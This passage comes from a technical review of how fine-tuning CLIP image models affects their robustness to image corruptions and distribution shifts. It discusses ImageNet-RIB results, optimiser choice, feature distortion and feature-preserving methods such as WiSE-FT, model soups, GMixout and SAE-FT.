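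The zero-shot score looks low, which probably accounts for part of that 24-point gain. The model's clean accuracy in ImageNet-RIB is 64.4%, while Maharana and colleagues measured 67.7% for the same encoder and *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* reported 68.3%. The most likely cause is a difference in captions or class names. Wang and colleagues, who averaged 80 captions per class, got 43.9% on ImageNet-C, nearly six points above the ImageNet-RIB figure.

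| ViT-B/16 model | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP zero-shot, in ImageNet-RIB | 64.4% | 38.2% | 26.2 | 59% |
| CLIP zero-shot, Wang and colleagues | 68.4% | 43.9% | 24.5 | 64% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.3% | 62.6% | 22.7 | 73% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21K-P | 84.3% | 61.4% | 22.9 | 73% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21K with AugReg | 84.5% | 66.5% | 18.0 | 79% |

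Even against the higher zero-shot score, fine-tuning adds 17 points on clean images and 19 on corrupted ones, so the drop shrinks and the share retained rises. Three other CLIP models in ImageNet-RIB also become more accurate and retain a larger share of their clean accuracy: OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images. Their ImageNet-C accuracy rises by 16 to 22 points, about as much as their clean accuracy. The drop shrinks for the ViT-B/16 but hardly changes for the two ViT-B/32 models.

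The training recipe is a more serious problem for the comparison. Hwang and colleagues downloaded the fine-tuned model from timm, a library of image models, so they had no control over its training. The model is unusually good. Its clean accuracy is 4.6 points higher than that of the fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, and it averages 58.1% on the five natural shifts, compared with 52.8% for that model. If the recipe included strong augmentation, some of the gain on ImageNet-C may come from training images that resembled the corruptions. The 62.6% is evidence of what careful fine-tuning on more than a million images can achieve, and a team's first attempt could well do worse.

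Fine-tuned CLIP is also no more robust than a good supervised model. The two supervised models in the table were trained on versions of ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection of about 14 million images, and then on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, one scores about a point below fine-tuned CLIP and the other scores four points above it. The better one used AugReg, a package of augmentation and regularisation. Hwang and colleagues say it scores well because AugReg includes some of the benchmark's corruptions, such as brightness and contrast, but their results for individual corruptions don't fit that explanation very well.

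| Corruption | CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | Supervised with AugReg |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 80% | 80% |
| Contrast | 70% | 65% |
| JPEG compression | 70% | 74% |
| Gaussian noise | 58% | 67% |
| Shot noise | 58% | 66% |
| Impulse noise | 58% | 66% |

The supervised model's lead over CLIP comes largely from the three noises. It leads by less on blur and JPEG compression, ties on brightness, and loses on contrast. Direct overlap between AugReg's augmentations and the test corruptions explains little of the lead, but AugReg may still be responsible for it, since training on varied images can help with corruptions outside the recipe.

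Full-scale ImageNet training seems to make CLIP more accurate on corrupted images because it makes CLIP more accurate in general. The fine-tuned model is about as accurate on corrupted images as a supervised model with the same accuracy on clean images.

### Fine-tuning again on a smaller dataset

Few users have a million labelled images. ImageNet-RIB is mainly about what happens when someone takes a pretrained model and trains it further on a small dataset. It uses eight datasets related to ImageNet: the five natural shifts above, ImageNet-C, and two that algorithms made from ImageNet's validation photographs, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing. Hwang and colleagues fine-tune a model on one of the eight, test it on the other seven, and repeat this with a fresh copy of the model for each dataset. (Training on ImageNet-C breaks that benchmark's own rule, as they acknowledge.)

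The score for training on dataset i is

$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

where n = 8, $A_i^{(j)}$ is accuracy on dataset j after training on dataset i, and $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is accuracy on dataset j before it. This is relative robustness averaged over seven test sets. The mean robustness improvement, or mRI, averages the score over all eight choices of training set. An mRI of −10 means that fine-tuning cost ten points of accuracy on other datasets. Since five of the eight datasets are natural shifts, the mRI alone says little about corruption.

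In the main experiment, most models have already trained on ImageNet, which gives them a classifier for its 1,000 classes. Each then trains for ten more epochs (passes through the data) using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001. The CLIP models' robustness falls sharply under this recipe. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has an mRI of −38.0 and LAION-2B's has −38.1, compared with −5.5 for the supervised AugReg model. The next table gives the OpenAI and AugReg models' accuracy on ImageNet-C after each round of training.

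| Further training on | CLIP, all 15 corruptions | CLIP, JPEG | CLIP, Gaussian noise | Supervised, all 15 | Supervised, JPEG | Supervised, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.6% | 70% | 58% | 66.5% | 74% | 67% |
| ImageNetV2 | 25.7% | 36% | 18% | 64.4% | 73% | 64% |
| ImageNet-A | 8.9% | 12% | 7% | 56.3% | 68% | 57% |
| ImageNet-R | 22.2% | 28% | 17% | 55.7% | 65% | 54% |
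| ImageNet Sketch | 7.2% | 12% | 7% | 54.8% | 65% | 54% |
| ObjectNet | 10.6% | 14% | 7% | 54.9% | 67% | 55% |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | 32.8% | 43% | 20% | 61.5% | 72% | 61% |
| ImageNet-Drawing | 23.0% | 26% | 18% | 59.9% | 70% | 57% |

Averaged over the seven training sets, CLIP's accuracy on JPEG-compressed images falls from 70% to 24% after fine-tuning, and its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise falls from 58% to 13%. The two drops are about the same number of points, but CLIP keeps a third of its former accuracy under compression and less than a quarter under noise. Accuracy under shot and impulse noise is within five points of accuracy under Gaussian noise in every row. These results do not include speckle noise.

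Some of this loss may come from classes missing from the fine-tuning data rather than from image corruption. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ObjectNet shares only 113 with it. A model that learned to predict only 200 classes could score at most 20% on ImageNet-C, however well its encoder handled noise. Hwang and colleagues cite a study by Mai and colleagues, which found that such losses largely reflect badly scaled scores for the missing classes and that recalibrating the scores recovers much of the accuracy. But CLIP's accuracy also collapses after training on ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, which cover all 1,000 classes.

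Fine-tuning can also lower CLIP's accuracy on clean images. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/32 on ImageNetV2, a dataset designed to match ImageNet as closely as possible. The model's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 82.6% to 50.6%, while that of a supervised ViT-B/32 given the same training fell from 80.7% to 78.8%. The damage to the CLIP model was general but worst on noisy images. It kept 61% of its clean accuracy, 52% of its accuracy under JPEG compression and 36% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise.

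### Familiar photographs and unrelated cars

In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ImageNet's validation set. This should have made ImageNet-C an easier test, because every image in it is a corrupted copy of one the models had just trained on.

| ViT-B/16 model | Accuracy on the training photographs | ImageNet-C before | ImageNet-C after | ImageNetV2 before | ImageNetV2 after |
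|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 99.9% | 62.6% | 45.7% | 75.7% | 59.9% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 99.9% | 63.0% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 59.4% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21K with AugReg | 99.9% | 66.5% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 70.6% |

During fine-tuning, OpenAI's CLIP learned to classify almost every photograph, but it then misclassified more than half of the corrupted copies. The supervised model gained 3.2 points on ImageNet-C but lost 3.4 points on ImageNetV2, whose pictures were new to it, so its gain probably comes from having seen the ImageNet-C pictures in uncorrupted form. CLIP lost 16.9 points on ImageNet-C and would presumably have lost more on corrupted copies of photographs it had not seen.

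The largest drops came from fine-tuning on Stanford Cars, a dataset with 196 classes of car. Hwang and colleagues used ViT-B/32 models that had not trained on ImageNet, and kept the classifier made from captions. The accuracy of OpenAI's model fell from 35.9% to 2.6% on ImageNet-C and from 60.2% to 5.7% on clean ImageNet, so the model lost nearly all its ability to classify ImageNet images, corrupted or not.

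A user who wants to classify cars may not mind, but nobody in this experiment tested the model on corrupted pictures of cars, the test that would matter to that user. Likewise, the reserve could accept a model that no longer recognises teapots if it recognises herons in compressed images. The experiments with matching training and test classes are more relevant to the reserve, especially those with ImageNetV2 and the validation set. They show lower accuracy on corrupted images from the same task, though only with this way of training.

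### How the optimiser changes the result

Hwang and colleagues chose SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 because it is a standard setting for ImageNet classifiers. People who fine-tune CLIP usually use AdamW with a learning rate around 0.00001. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with those settings, most of the collapse disappeared. The table gives the mRI for each setting.

| ViT-B/16 model | SGD, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.00001 |
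|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after ImageNet training | −38.0 | −58.6 | −5.7 |
| LAION-2B, after ImageNet training | −38.1 | −56.1 | −4.8 |
| OpenAI, from zero-shot | −31.2 | −47.7 | −0.9 |
| LAION-400M, from zero-shot | −32.5 | −49.2 | −2.2 |
| LAION-2B, from zero-shot | −37.4 | −52.1 | −2.6 |

With the gentler setting, all five models still reached at least 99.6% accuracy on their training data, so its benefit did not come from preventing them from learning. By contrast, with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, two supervised models lost 30.5 and 49.2 points, and the CLIP models failed even to fit their training data.

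The two optimisers use the learning rate η differently. Leaving out momentum, SGD changes a weight w with gradient g by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g$$

AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and of its square, v. Apart from weight decay, it changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so every weight moves by about η per step. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.01 and another a gradient of 1. SGD at 0.001 moves the first by 0.00001 and the second by 0.001. AdamW at 0.00001 moves both by 0.00001. SGD therefore concentrates its changes in the weights with the largest gradients, which might be how it destroys features that CLIP needs elsewhere. This is a guess, but it would explain another of Hwang and colleagues' findings. They lowered the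 learning rate of SGD as far as 0.00005 and trained for longer, and the forgetting mostly arrived later. Once the model fitted the new data, its mRI was still well below the supervised model's −5.5. Slower SGD would still concentrate its changes in the same weights.

Other settings mattered less. Repeating the main experiment with different random seeds barely changed the results. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, did not help. The LAION-2B model's mRI was −38.1 without it and −59.3 at the strongest setting.

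The validation-set and Stanford Cars results come from fine-tuning CLIP using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. A team that uses these settings could see serious losses, but a team that uses AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 can expect a much smaller loss. It is hard to say how much smaller the loss would be on corrupted images, because the mRI averages all the datasets together. An mRI of −0.9 could include a larger loss on ImageNet-C, partly offset by gains on other datasets.

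Even within the usual range for AdamW, the learning rate affects robustness, at least under natural shift. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and found that raising the rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under natural shift by 8. Training for ten epochs at 0.00003 or at 0.000003 gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A team that chose its learning rate by clean accuracy alone would miss this difference. The experiment didn't test corruptions, but they seem likely to behave similarly. If they do, the reserve should compress some of its held-out photographs and check accuracy on those as well before choosing a learning rate.

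### Does more pretraining make the loss worse?

Hwang and colleagues conclude from their main results that the CLIP models with the most pretraining data end up the least robust after fine-tuning. For ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned from zero-shot with SGD, average accuracy over the eight datasets changes as follows.

| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | mRI | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
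| LAION-100M | 38.6% | −7.3 | 31.3% |
| LAION-400M | 42.6% | −23.8 | 18.8% |
| LAION-2B | 48.7% | −33.0 | 15.7% |

Fine-tuning on Stanford Cars also reverses which of the two models is more accurate on corrupted images. The LAION-2B model's ImageNet-C accuracy falls from 41.6% to 2.9%, while the LAION-100M model's falls from 27.3% to 20.8%.

Hwang and colleagues argue that higher starting accuracy does not explain why some models lose more accuracy than others, because the supervised AugReg model starts at almost the same level as the ImageNet-trained CLIP models and loses only 5.5 points. This is a good argument, although the models differ in their training objective as well as in the amount of data. The comparison among CLIP models also has a weakness, because the LAION-100M model comes from a separate research project on captions that repeat the text visible in an image. It may therefore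 differ from the others in more than the number of training images.

The evidence from CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder is weaker. The model pretrained on 12 million images lost 7.1 points and the one pretrained on 15 million lost 2.6, while OpenAI's lost 24.1. But the first two started at only 21.4% and 15.3%, and all three were between 12% and 15% after fine-tuning, so the small losses partly reflect low starting accuracy. Architecture also makes a difference. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network pretrained on LAION-2B, lost 16.9 points, while ViT-B/16 lost 37.4.

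The claim about pretraining scale looks much weaker under AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001. When ViT-B/16 is fine-tuned from zero-shot, the LAION-2B model drops 2.6 points from 53.5%, and the LAION-400M model drops 2.2 points from 50.2%. The model with more pretraining data therefore stays ahead, at about 51% to 48%. Hwang and colleagues are right that CLIP models with ImageNet training still lose more than supervised ones at this setting. But the zero-shot results give a team that fine-tunes gently little reason to prefer a CLIP model with a smaller pretraining set.

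### Overfitting, image style and dataset size

Hwang and colleagues tested several explanations for the collapse, mostly with SGD. The first was early overfitting, meaning that CLIP might memorise the new images too quickly. CLIP learned them more slowly than the supervised AugReg model did, though its accuracy on the other datasets dropped sharply early in training. Stopping at the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out images did not help, and the LAION-2B model's mRI was slightly worse, at −40.4.

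This rules out fast memorisation as the cause, but not overfitting in the everyday sense of fitting the training images at the expense of similar new ones. After training on the validation set, OpenAI's model scored 99.9% on those photographs, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell by 15.8 points to 59.9%.

Accuracy can collapse even without an unusual image style. Several of the fine-tuning sets contain sketches or cartoons, but the validation set contains ordinary photographs and still caused a collapse. Style does seem to affect how bad the collapse is. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing consist of the same validation photographs redrawn by an algorithm, so the number of images and their subjects stay constant. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 45.7% on ImageNet-C after training on the original photographs, 32.8% after training on the cartoon versions and 23.0% after training on the drawings. Since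 ImageNet-C consists of altered photographs, it makes sense that training on photographs hurt accuracy least.

Dataset size is the best supported of the explanations Hwang and colleagues tested. They fine-tuned the zero-shot LAION-2B model on small subsets of ImageNet's training set. With fewer images per class, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the other datasets, and changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not remove the pattern. They also fine-tuned models on small samples from the eight benchmark datasets. With a handful of images, CLIP's accuracy on other datasets collapsed, then recovered as the samples grew. The supervised models' accuracy declined gradually as they adapted to more of the new data.

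The size of the fine-tuning set helps explain why the two main results on ImageNet-C differ. CLIP models fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set, which has about 1,280 images per class, improved on corrupted images. Those fine-tuned on the validation set, which has 50 per class, got worse. The comparison is rough because training on the full set used timm's recipe, while training on the validation set used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. Size is clearly not the only factor, since CLIP had 7.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C after fine-tuning on ImageNet Sketch, which has about 50,000 images, and 8.9% after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, which has 7,500.

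The reserve has several thousand photographs of three species, which is more images per class than the validation set but far fewer in total. ImageNet-RIB has no dataset like that, so the reserve can't estimate its risk from the number of images alone.

### Changes inside the encoder

To find out where the damage occurs, Hwang and colleagues compared the layers of each model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R. They used centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which measures how similarly two networks represent the same set of images. In its simplest form, it is

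$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where each row of X holds one network's outputs for an image, each row of Y holds the other's for the same image, and each column has an average of zero. The double bars with an F mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two representations match up to rotation and overall scale, and it is near 0 if they have nothing in common.

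The deeper layers changed most in all the models. In the CLIP models, the earlier layers also changed a great deal, especially the second linear layer of the feed-forward part of the sixth transformer block. That layer changed more in models with more pretraining data, and the change was most obvious on images from outside the fine-tuning set.

Freezing that layer made the collapse worse, lowering the LAION-2B model's mRI from −38.1 to −50.1. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the shift in this layer accompanies the collapse without causing it, and they leave the mechanism open. The other layers may have had to change more to make up for the frozen one. Training only a linear classifier, with the whole encoder frozen, lowered the same model's score by just 2 points, so the damage must come from changes to the encoder, even if no single layer causes it.

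In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared the behaviour, rather than the weights, of 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. One test used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation photographs for natural factors such as pose, background and colour. For each factor, they checked whether a model did better on photographs labelled with that factor than its overall accuracy would predict.

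Fine-tuned CLIP models did better than zero-shot ones on photographs with an unusual pattern or a partly visible object, and worse on those with an unusual texture or an object that appeared larger than usual. Tu and colleagues suspect that standard fine-tuning teaches CLIP spurious correlations. They found that no fine-tuning method helped consistently across the factors, all of which are natural variations. They compared large groups of models rather than each model with its own fine-tuned version, so differences in architecture and pretraining may account for some of these results.

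Their finding on shape bias has a closer connection to corruption. Researchers measure it with images whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The usual score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Zero-shot CLIP models tend to classify images by shape rather than texture. Tu and colleagues found that this tendency weakens after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and that how much it weakens depends strongly on the fine-tuning method.

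On ImageNet-C, zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 keeps 73% of its clean accuracy under JPEG compression and 58% under Gaussian noise, by Wang and colleagues' figures. The version fine-tuned on ImageNet keeps more, 82% and 68%, in Hwang and colleagues' results. The loss of shape bias in fine-tuned CLIP should lower these shares, because JPEG compression and noise damage fine texture more than outlines, and so should do more harm to a model that relies more on texture. The comparison can't rule out this effect, since the figures come from two laboratories and neither group measured the shape bias of these models. If the effect exists, the benefits of full ImageNet training outweighed it in this model.

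## Fine-tuning methods that preserve pretrained features

The usual fine-tuning loss does nothing to preserve pretrained features that aren't needed to predict the new labels. Researchers have tried to preserve them by training the parts of the model in a different order, averaging the weights of several models, and penalising changes to the embeddings. They have tested these methods mostly on natural distribution shifts. Zero-shot CLIP has less of an advantage on corrupted images, so preserving its features may help much less there.

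### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation of the damage. People often add a classifier with random weights to a pretrained encoder and train both together. The classifier's outputs are badly wrong at first, and the gradients that correct them also change the encoder's features for inputs like those in the training set. Features for other inputs stay the same, so the classifier ends up fitting the changed features but not the unchanged ones.

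For a two-layer linear network the argument is exact. Let a matrix B be the encoder and a vector v the classifier, so that the output for an input x is $v^\top Bx$. With squared error, the gradient of the loss for one training example (x, y) with respect to B is

$$2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\; v\,x^\top$$

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then $x^\top u = 0$, so the gradient for the encoder B multiplied by u is zero, and Bu stays the same however long training lasts. But the classifier v changes to fit the new values of Bx. As a result, when a shifted image has a component along u, the classifier no longer matches that part of the encoder.

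Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the target is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the classifier multiplies the result by v, so v = 1 would give the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0.2 and updates both the encoder and the classifier. Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps v² − b₁² constant, so training stops at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.26, where their product is 1. Because x₂ is always 0 in the training data, b₂ stays at 1. The resulting model computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the training data but gives x₂ about a fifth too little weight.

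Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole model starting from the trained classifier. In the example, the probe brings v to 1 while b₁ stays at 1, which leaves no error, so the second stage changes nothing. With real data, some error remains after the first stage, but the encoder receives smaller gradients than it would without the probe. Across ten datasets with natural shifts, full fine-tuning was on average 7 points less accurate on shifted images than a linear probe, and the two-stage method was 10 points more accurate than full fine-tuning.

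CLIP probably needs the two-stage method less than other models, because its captions already supply a sensible classifier. In the example, starting v at 0.9 would give x₁ + 0.95x₂, a much smaller distortion. Wortsman and colleagues begin full fine-tuning from the zero-shot classifier for this reason, but their ViT-B/16 still lost 4.3 points on natural shifts, so a random classifier can't be the whole cause. The two-stage method did little for CLIP in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which trained on one style of image from DomainNet, such as sketches, and tested on the others. Average accuracy on the other styles was 60.0% for the two-stage method, 61.5% for full fine-tuning and 62.4% for a linear probe.

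The linear argument suggests that preserving features should help more with new sources than with noise. If u is a direction that matters at another wetland, it carries information about the bird, and the model should keep responding to it as before. Random noise carries no such information, so the model should ideally ignore it. Clean training images provide no gradient towards ignoring it, and a method that leaves Bu unchanged from pretraining also preserves the encoder's existing sensitivity to noise. This is only a rough guide, because real encoders are not linear and real photographs contain some grain.

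### Miscalibrated scores for absent classes

A rival explanation is the miscalibration mentioned earlier. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024), Mai and colleagues fine-tuned models on only some of a task's classes. Accuracy on the absent classes fell sharply, but the features that distinguish those classes had often improved.

Suppose the nature reserve's classifier also covers storks and spoonbills, but the reserve fine-tunes it only on labelled photographs of herons and egrets. A stork photograph might then score 27 for "heron", 24 for "egret", 25 for "stork" and 21 for "spoonbill". The model wrongly answers "heron", although it still ranks "stork" well above "spoonbill". Adding 4 to the scores of the two classes absent from fine-tuning corrects the error. Too large a constant would make the model label herons as storks, so the reserve has to choose it carefully.

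Both explanations can be right, because they apply to different drops in accuracy. Miscalibration could account for much of the collapse after training on Stanford Cars, but not for the drops after training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because no classes were absent from training. The reserve would likewise have no absent classes to recalibrate if it trained on every species it wants to recognise.

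### Weight interpolation

WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues propose, adds one step after ordinary fine-tuning. It averages every weight with its original value:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and α is between 0 and 1. A weight that moved from 0.30 to 0.50 becomes 0.40 at α = 0.5. The result is a single model that runs at the usual speed, and trying another α requires no further training.

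If fine-tuning changed only the linear classifier, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The encoder g is identical in both, so

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\, g(x)^\top W_1$$

Averaging outputs helps if the models make different mistakes and the model that is right tends to have the larger lead. For instance, on a photograph of a heron from the reserve, the fine-tuned classifier might put "heron" ahead by 4 and the zero-shot classifier might put "egret" ahead by 1, so the average puts "heron" ahead by 1.5. On a photograph of a heron from another wetland, the fine-tuned classifier might put "egret" ahead by 1 and the zero-shot one might put "heron" ahead by 3, and the average is again right. Wortsman and colleagues observed roughly this pattern, with the zero-shot classifier having the larger leads under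 natural shift and the fine-tuned one having them on ImageNet.

The equality breaks down after full fine-tuning, because weights in successive layers multiply each other. In a network that computes vbx, let Δv and Δb be the changes from fine-tuning. The output of the averaged weights minus the average of the outputs is

$$-\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta v\,\Delta b\; x$$

Suppose a model computes vbx. If v goes from 1 to 1.2 and b from 1 to 0.9, the output of the model with averaged weights (α = 0.5) differs from the average of the two models' outputs by only 0.005x. But a model with v = b = 1 and another with v = b = −1 both compute x, and averaging their weights gives a model that computes 0. Similarly, averaging the weights of two large networks that started from different random weights usually gives a model no better than a random classifier.

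Wortsman and colleagues prove that the two kinds of averaging agree whenever the output is a linear function of the weights along the path from θ₀ to θ₁. No theorem guarantees this for CLIP, so the method's success after full fine-tuning is an empirical finding. In practice, the two kinds of averaging do differ. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares the embeddings from each with the zero-shot model's, using CKA, the similarity measure that Hwang and colleagues used. The similarity was 0.83 when the weights were averaged and 0.67 when the two models' embeddings were averaged directly.

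The table shows how Wortsman and colleagues' ViT-B/16 changes with α after full fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| α | ImageNet | Average of five natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.75 | 82.6% | 59.8% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model outperforms both of the models it combines on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this value when no better one is known. With a larger encoder, this value also raised accuracy on the training task for all seven datasets they tried, from 91.6% to 93.3% on Stanford Cars, for example. These gains, too, concern only natural shift.

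### Model soups and GMixout

A model soup averages the weights of several models that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different settings or random seeds. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) introduced the method. The "greedy" version adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall. Unlike WiSE-FT, a soup does not have to include the zero-shot model.

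Aminbeidokhti and colleagues use an earlier decomposition of squared error to explain why soups work. For an average of M models, the expected error on shifted data is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + O(\bar\Pi^2)$$

Bias is the error of the average prediction. Variance measures how much the models' predictions scatter around that average, and covariance measures how much they vary together. The last term grows as the models' weights move away from their average. With M = 5, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.6, compared with 1 for a single model. If all five models made identical errors, the covariance would be 1 and averaging would not help. Averaging also can't remove bias, so if every model confuses noisy egrets with herons for the same reason, the soup will too.

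Making a five-model soup takes five training runs. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues propose GMixout, which aims for a similar effect in one run. It builds on Mixout, a technique from language modelling. At each training step, Mixout picks a random subset of the weights to train and temporarily returns the others to their pretrained values. Each subset makes a slightly different network, and training blends many of them.

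GMixout keeps the same subset, by default about a tenth of the weights, for an episode of k steps, such as 100. This gives each partial network time to become different from the others. The values to which the remaining weights return, called the anchor, also move during training. At the end of episode i, the new anchor is

$$\Phi_i = \lambda\,\Phi_{i-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_i$$

where Δᵢ contains the weights after the episode. Because the episode began at the old anchor, this keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the movement. At the default λ = 0.5, the method resembles WiSE-FT repeated after every episode, with the latest anchor in place of the zero-shot model. The model can therefore still travel a long way if the task demands it.

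After training on DomainNet sketches, GMixout reached 75.3% on the other styles, compared with 69.8% for Mixout. A version with the moving anchor but no random subsets reached only 68.3%, so the anchor alone does not explain the gain. In a test with batches of 16 images, GMixout used 2.6 GB of memory, compared with 3.2 GB for full fine-tuning and 16 GB for five models trained in parallel. Each step took 123 milliseconds instead of 70, so training may not be faster.

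### Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (FLYP; Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) keeps the text encoder and continues training with the contrastive loss from pretraining. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a heron", and updates both encoders. The updated text encoder then produces the classifier's weights.

Contrastive fine-tuning suits a task with many classes better than one with three. A batch with ten heron photographs also has ten identical heron captions, but the loss treats only one of them as correct for each photograph. The model can give that caption a probability of at most 1/10, so the loss for the photograph can't fall below ln 10, or about 2.3. The gradients still push herons away from egrets, but the duplicates in each batch add an unavoidable penalty that depends on their number.

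Fine-tuning with the original contrastive loss does not reliably protect robustness. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' tests, FLYP averaged 63.7% on the unfamiliar DomainNet styles, 2.2 points above full fine-tuning but 6.4 points below zero-shot CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues used a contrastive loss to fine-tune both encoders of BASIC-L, a stronger model of the same type as CLIP. Its average accuracy on the five natural shifts fell from 84.1% to 76.3%, and averaging the fine-tuned and zero-shot weights equally (α = 0.5) raised it to 83.4%. FLYP may have advantages that BASIC-L's recipe lacked, but averaging can clearly still help after fine-tuning with a contrastive loss.

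### Penalising new features with SAE-FT

SAE-FT, from Morelli and colleagues, controls the embeddings instead of the weights. It assumes that a concept such as "ladder" corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, and that an image's embedding is roughly a weighted sum of a few such directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them. For an embedding r it computes

$$s = \text{TopK}(W_e r), \qquad \tilde r = W_d\, s$$

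The matrix $W_e$ turns r into a longer list of scores. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. $W_d$ then uses the remaining scores to rebuild the embedding as $\tilde r$, which training brings as close to r as possible. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature.

Morelli and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the embeddings of zero-shot CLIP and applied it, unchanged, to fine-tuned models.

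| Model | CKA with zero-shot | Variance left unexplained | Feature overlap with zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned with an L2 penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

For the fine-tuned model, the autoencoder reconstructs embeddings less accurately than an all-zero prediction would. Morelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erases about 80% of the semantic concepts. That may be too strong, since a concept could survive in a new direction that the old autoencoder doesn't detect. But rotation alone can't explain the change, because rotations don't affect CKA, which still falls to 0.40.

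The L2 penalty in the last row is simple. It adds $\lambda\|\Delta r\|^2$ to the loss, where Δr is the difference between the fine-tuned and zero-shot embeddings of the same image. This keeps the embeddings close to the originals but treats every direction alike. SAE-FT uses the autoencoder to decide which changes should cost more:

$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\|\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k^{\text{ft}}|$$

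Here Δs is the change in the feature scores, p is the number of features, and $s_k^{\text{ft}}$ is the score of feature k in the fine-tuned model. The squared term penalises any part of the change that the known features can't express. $m_k$ is 1 if feature k was already active in the zero-shot embedding of that image, so the sum penalises only newly active features. Since TopK always keeps K features, the encoder can avoid this penalty only by keeping the original features and changing their strengths.

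In an illustrative example from Morelli and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP mistakes a fire engine for a pickup truck. SAE-FT strengthens the existing "ladder" feature and weakens "red paint", which both vehicles can have. The autoencoder stays fixed during fine-tuning and isn't needed to run the finished model.

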